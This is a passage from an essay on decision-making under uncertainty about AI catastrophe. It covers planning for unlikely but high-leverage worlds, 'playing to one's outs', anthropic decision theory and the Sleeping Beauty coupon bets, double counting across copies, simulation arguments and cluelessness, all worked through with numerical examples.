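and all of it comes from the sensitive world. If a second project would add 0.2 points in that world and nothing elsewhere, she should switch to it. She doesn't need to know how likely the sensitive world is to see this, since the 10 per cent applies to both projects.

None of this makes the sensitive world more likely. Her credence in it is still 10 per cent, so she should refuse an even-money £1 bet that the world is sensitive, which would lose her 80p on average.

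She also needs her credence when the alternative does good in robust worlds too. Suppose the same money would buy bed nets that save 1,000 people from malaria in either kind of world. With 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points is worth 800,000 lives, so she should fund the project. If her credence in the sensitive world were 1 in 100,000, the project would be worth only 80 lives and she should buy the nets. Someone who acted as if the world were certainly sensitive would value the project at 8 million lives and never buy the nets.

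### Playing to one's outs

The best-known version of this argument comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Players call a card an "out" if drawing it would let them win from a losing position. If two of the forty cards left in a player's deck are outs, she has only a 5 per cent chance of drawing one next turn. She should still play so that either card would win her the game, because if she draws neither, she loses however she plays. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (landfish, 2022) recommends this attitude to people who think AI will probably kill everyone.

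The essay responds to an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky urged such people to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so doubling the odds always adds one unit. This measure makes progress visible when survival is very unlikely, but its units differ in value. Doubling even odds raises the chance of survival from 50 to about 67 per cent, while doubling odds of 1 to 999 raises it from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent.

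That difference supports planning for the more hopeful world, even if no world is completely robust. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that the chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, and otherwise think it is 50 per cent. Work that would double the odds of survival in either world has an expected gain of about 0.09 percentage points from the first and 1.7 from the second, so about 19 times as much of the benefit comes from the less likely world.

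Several commenters on landfish's essay object that a Magic player can usually list her outs, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. A plan that gambles on one of them may ruin others. For instance, a reckless campaign might have a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone but destroy the trust between governments that other routes depend on. If those routes together had a 5 per cent chance, the campaign would do far more harm than good, and its organisers might never notice because they hadn't thought of the other routes. One commenter adds that a few people with such plans can outweigh many with good ones, because doing great damage is easier than solving the problem.

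landfish agrees that finding outs is difficult, and says that people who know of none should spend their time looking. The advice then becomes to learn more about the situation, and one critic thinks it would be clearer to say so without the card game. But the critics don't dispute the calculation itself, only whether anyone has the list of possibilities that it requires.

### One assumption, then another

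Yudkowsky's post also warned against planning for conveniently improbable worlds, as when someone learns an unpleasant fact, reasons that if it is true everyone is doomed anyway, and decides to assume that it is false. He wrote that people who do this rarely stop at one such assumption.

For example, a man might assume that AI will advance slowly, that governments will cooperate and that a particular safety method will work. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of being true, he is planning for a world with a probability of 0.1 per cent. A project that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival only in that world has an expected gain of 0.0001 percentage points, a hundredth of the gain from the woman's project. A duller project that adds 0.001 percentage points whether or not his assumptions hold would be ten times as good as his. He is likely to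 reject it, because it would be a hundred times worse in the world he assumes.

Yudkowsky said that if expected value could ever justify such an assumption, it could justify exactly one. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the number of assumptions matters less than their joint probability, which people may overestimate if they forget to multiply. Suppose slow progress has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would make cooperation 90 per cent likely, and both together would make the safety method 90 per cent likely to work. The probability of all three is then about 8 per cent, only slightly lower than that of slow progress alone.

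landfish distinguishes assuming something because it is comfortable from working on something that has to succeed if humanity is to survive. Suppose survival requires three independent successes, each with a 10 per cent chance. A researcher who raises one of these chances to 20 per cent doubles humanity's chance of survival, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. She can do this while fully expecting the other two to fail. Her work is worthwhile if she has no better use for her time, and she has not had to pretend that anything is likelier than it is.

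Yudkowsky also thought that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something unexpected goes right and people are in a position to use it. This is a reason to keep money, skills and a reputation for honesty, which are useful in many possible worlds, rather than stake everything on one world.

If the same action were best in every world, we wouldn't need to assume anything about which world we are in. One forum post argues that this is true of work on AI alignment, even in "anomalous" worlds, such as one where aliens land in your garden and invite you on a magical adventure. It suggests declining and getting back to work. One commenter would probably go, because the adventure seems likelier than ordinary work to let him make a decisive difference. Another points out that an anomalous world might contain a shorter route to a good future, for instance if whoever was simulating us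 offered control of the simulation as a prize, so we would at least have to investigate. These cases show that people can have the same aim in every world and still need a different plan for each.

### What a coupon is worth to Sleeping Beauty

In these calculations, each person's choice has a separate effect. This may not hold in anthropic problems, where many people in the same situation may all make the same choice. Deciding what to do then requires settling how to count their choices, as well as how likely each world is.

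Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, looks for the right decision without first deciding between SSA and SIA. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday after giving her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. She can't tell what day it is when she wakes. The probability of tails is then 1/2 on SSA and 2/3 on SIA.

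Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same decision every time, because she has the same information. If she wants to make as much money as possible in total, buying at a price of £x has an expected value of

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so on Sunday she should resolve to buy at any price below about 67p. If she instead cares about the average gain per waking, the 2 disappears and the expected value is

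½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

so she should pay no more than 50p. The first price is the one we would expect from someone who accepts SIA and the second from someone who accepts SSA, but both calculations use only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2. What differs is how much she values her gains on the two days.

If Beauty cares about an average, her highest price depends on whom she includes in it. Including ten other people raises the price to about 65p, and the price approaches 67p as more are included. Armstrong compares this problem to the way SSA's probabilities change with the reference class.

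The same method applies to the thousand planets whose inhabitants burned a new fuel. Suppose every survivor can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the sensitive hypothesis is true. There is a 0.5 probability that 100 survivors each gain £(1 − x), a 0.05 probability that 1,000 survivors each lose £x, and a 0.45 probability that nobody survives to buy one. Someone who cares about the survivors' total gain should pay up to 50p, or up to 91p if they care about the average gain.

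These prices match the credences of 50 per cent from the ordinary calculation and 91 per cent from the survivors-only calculation. Someone can therefore act consistently on the 91 per cent figure, but only if they think that a thousand people losing £1 each is no worse than a hundred people losing £1 each. Few people who want to protect humanity would accept that.

Beauty can plan on Sunday for all her later wakings, but people on different planets have no common past in which to make a plan. Armstrong extends his method to such cases with "self-confirming linkings". A linking restricts the decisions that two people could jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For two people who reason identically, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, while "we will decide differently" is not. Under anthropic decision theory, you accept any self-confirming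 linking that the others would also accept, then maximise expected value using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong claims only that this theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. The theory also needs an agreed way to divide those gains among people who want different things.

He applies the theory to the doomsday argument and concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities imply. This conclusion is about how to act, and the theory does not establish whether the world really is sensitive.

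### Counting one's copies twice

Philosophers disagree about whether Beauty should take her other waking into account. A causal decision theorist considers only what her present choice will cause, so she counts one coupon. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about what she does on the other day, so she counts two if the coin landed tails. Each theory can be combined with either anthropic rule.

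| Anthropic rule | Probability of tails | Coupons counted on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 50p |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2 | 67p |
| SIA | 2/3 | 1 | 67p |
| SIA | 2/3 | 2 | 80p |

The two middle rows give the same result, so an observer who saw Beauty pay 65p could not tell which of the two combinations she used. As Armstrong notes, no one can infer her anthropic rule or her decision theory from her actions alone. In the last row, she counts the second waking twice, first to make tails more probable and then to double what tails is worth. If she therefore buys coupons at 75p, she loses an average of 12.5p per run of the experiment.

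Yudkowsky devised a dilemma in which the same mistake costs more. An experimenter makes twenty copies of you and puts them in separate rooms. If a coin lands heads, eighteen rooms are green and two are red, and if it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room, so you conclude that the probability of heads is 90 per cent. The experimenter then asks everyone in a green room whether to accept a deal that gives $1 to each person in a green room and takes $3 from each person in a red room. The deal goes ahead if they all say yes. You care equally about all your copies.

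| | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if everyone asked says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 people gain $1 | 2 people lose $3 | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 people gain $1 | 18 people lose $3 | −$52 |

With a 90 per cent probability of heads, saying yes has an expected value of 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52, or $5.60. But before you saw the colour of your room, you would have wanted everyone to say no, because saying yes in green rooms loses $20 on average. You already knew then that somebody would wake in a green room and have to answer.

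The mistake is in how each person counts the group's payoff, not in her 90 per cent credence. Suppose everyone in a green room can make a private bet that wins her $1 on heads and loses her $3 on tails. With the same credence, she should take the bet, for an expected gain of 60 cents. She would have agreed to this beforehand, since the bets together win $18 on heads and lose only $6 on tails. The group decision is different because a single outcome depends on everyone in a green room. On heads, eighteen people each treat the whole $12 as the result of their own answer, but on tails only two people do so with the $52 loss.

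Bostrom suggested dividing the responsibility. On heads you are responsible for an eighteenth of the outcome and on tails for half, so saying yes is worth

0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2

and you should refuse, as you would have planned. Yudkowsky disliked this solution at first, and considered whether his dilemma was a reason to stop treating one's own existence as evidence. But a commenter showed that the problem has nothing special to do with existence. Twenty ordinary people can draw marbles from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red or the reverse, and those who draw green face the same choice. Nobody would conclude that the colour of a marble is not evidence about the bucket.

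Another solution is to choose a policy before receiving the evidence and then follow it. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is based on this idea. *SUDT* describes a simplified version for anthropic problems, and says that the full theory gives obviously correct answers to many of them. It also acknowledges that when several people's choices affect one another, only very symmetric cases could be solved so far.

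Some philosophers hope to use bets to find out which credence is correct. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers bets whose payouts add up across Beauty's wakings. A causal decision theorist who gives heads a probability of 1/3 always maximises her total expected payout on such bets, while one who gives it 1/2 sometimes does not. But the paper starts from an example by the philosopher Shaw, who argues that the believer in 1/3 decides wrongly in a more complicated game. Success at additive bets therefore gives SIA some support, but that support depends on the type of bet and on wanting the largest total.

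The risk of double counting is greatest when people imagine that their choices settle the fate of many worlds. Under SIA, a hypothesis with 1,000 civilisations exactly like ours gets 1,000 times the weight of a hypothesis with only one. If you also reason that all 1,000 will make the same choice as you, and credit yourself with everything they achieve, you multiply by 1,000 again. The hypothesis then has a million times the influence on your decision, when either factor alone would have been enough.

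### If the turning point is a simulation

We seem to be at a turning point, which may be a sign that we are in a simulation of one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has argued that this possibility weakens the case for focusing on the far future. A simulation may end soon after the events that interest its makers, so people inside it may have no distant future to influence, but they can still help one another before it ends.

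For example, suppose there is one original civilisation and 999 simulations of it that will soon end. You can spend a year on a project that would save a million future people, or on helping one person today. If you are certain that you are in the original, the project does a million times as much good. If you could equally well be in any of the 1,000, the project saves an expected 1,000 people, while the alternative still helps one person for certain, so the project does only a thousand times as much expected good.

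You get the same ratio by counting everyone who will choose as you do. The original's million people are then certain to be saved, but choosing to help someone today helps 1,000 people, one in each world. It would be a mistake to combine the two methods by both dividing the project's benefit by 1,000 and multiplying the benefit of helping someone today by 1,000.

In this example, spending your year on the far future still does much more good, and more future people would widen the margin. But a larger future civilisation could also run more simulations, so their number may grow with the stakes. With a million simulations, the two uses of your year would be about equally good. The comparison also assumes that simulated people are conscious. If they aren't, helping them does no good, but our own consciousness would then show that we are not simulated. We can't estimate the number of simulations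 well enough to say how far the advantage shrinks, but we should not assume that apparent leverage has its full effect.

### When nobody knows which way to push

The project in the first example could only help, unlike most real projects. In a high-sensitivity world, a small action may just as easily do harm. Philosophers use the term cluelessness for the problem of not knowing whether an action will make the distant future better or worse.

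Let q be the probability that the woman's project pushes in the right direction, adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, and suppose that otherwise it subtracts 0.1. With a 10 per cent credence in the sensitive world, its expected gain is now

0.01 × (2q − 1) percentage points

If q is 0.6, the expected gain is 0.002 points, a fifth of the original figure, and if q is 0.5, it is zero. Greater sensitivity would not change this, because it multiplies the possible benefit and the possible harm by the same factor.

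Some cases of cluelessness are easy. The hurricanes that an open window might cause or prevent cancel out, so you can open it for the fresh air. Cases are harder when there are many reasons on each side and no way to weigh them. Early warnings about the dangers of AI, for example, led some people to work on safety, but they may also have encouraged others to found AI companies. Someone who considers both effects might only be able to say that q is between 0.4 and 0.7, which puts the expected gain between −0.002 and +0.004 points.

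A small bonus can show whether a person is clueless or merely indifferent. If two options are exactly equal, adding £10 to one should make her prefer it. But if she can't tell whether the AI warnings did more good or harm, she still won't know whether to issue another when someone offers her £10 to do so.

People have misjudged the distant future before. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a person in the Middle Ages who wants to improve the distant future. He might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the benefits of science. We could be missing something equally important.

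Some evidence on the other side comes from forecasters, the best of whom predict wars and elections much better than chance, even though such events have countless causes. But those events depend on human behaviour that we have seen many times, and the forecasters soon find out whether they were right. On the risks of AI, their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate. Their record is a good reason to trust careful judgement about next year's politics, but a much weaker one to trust it about the effects of a superintelligence.

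We don't need to be sure of every consequence before we act. We eat sandwiches without worrying that one might kill us through some unknown mechanism, because we understand food well and have eaten many sandwiches. Some work on AI is similar. An engineer who switches on a tested safeguard during a breakout can be fairly confident that it will make that breakout less harmful, even though she can't know how a narrowly avoided disaster will affect politics twenty years later.
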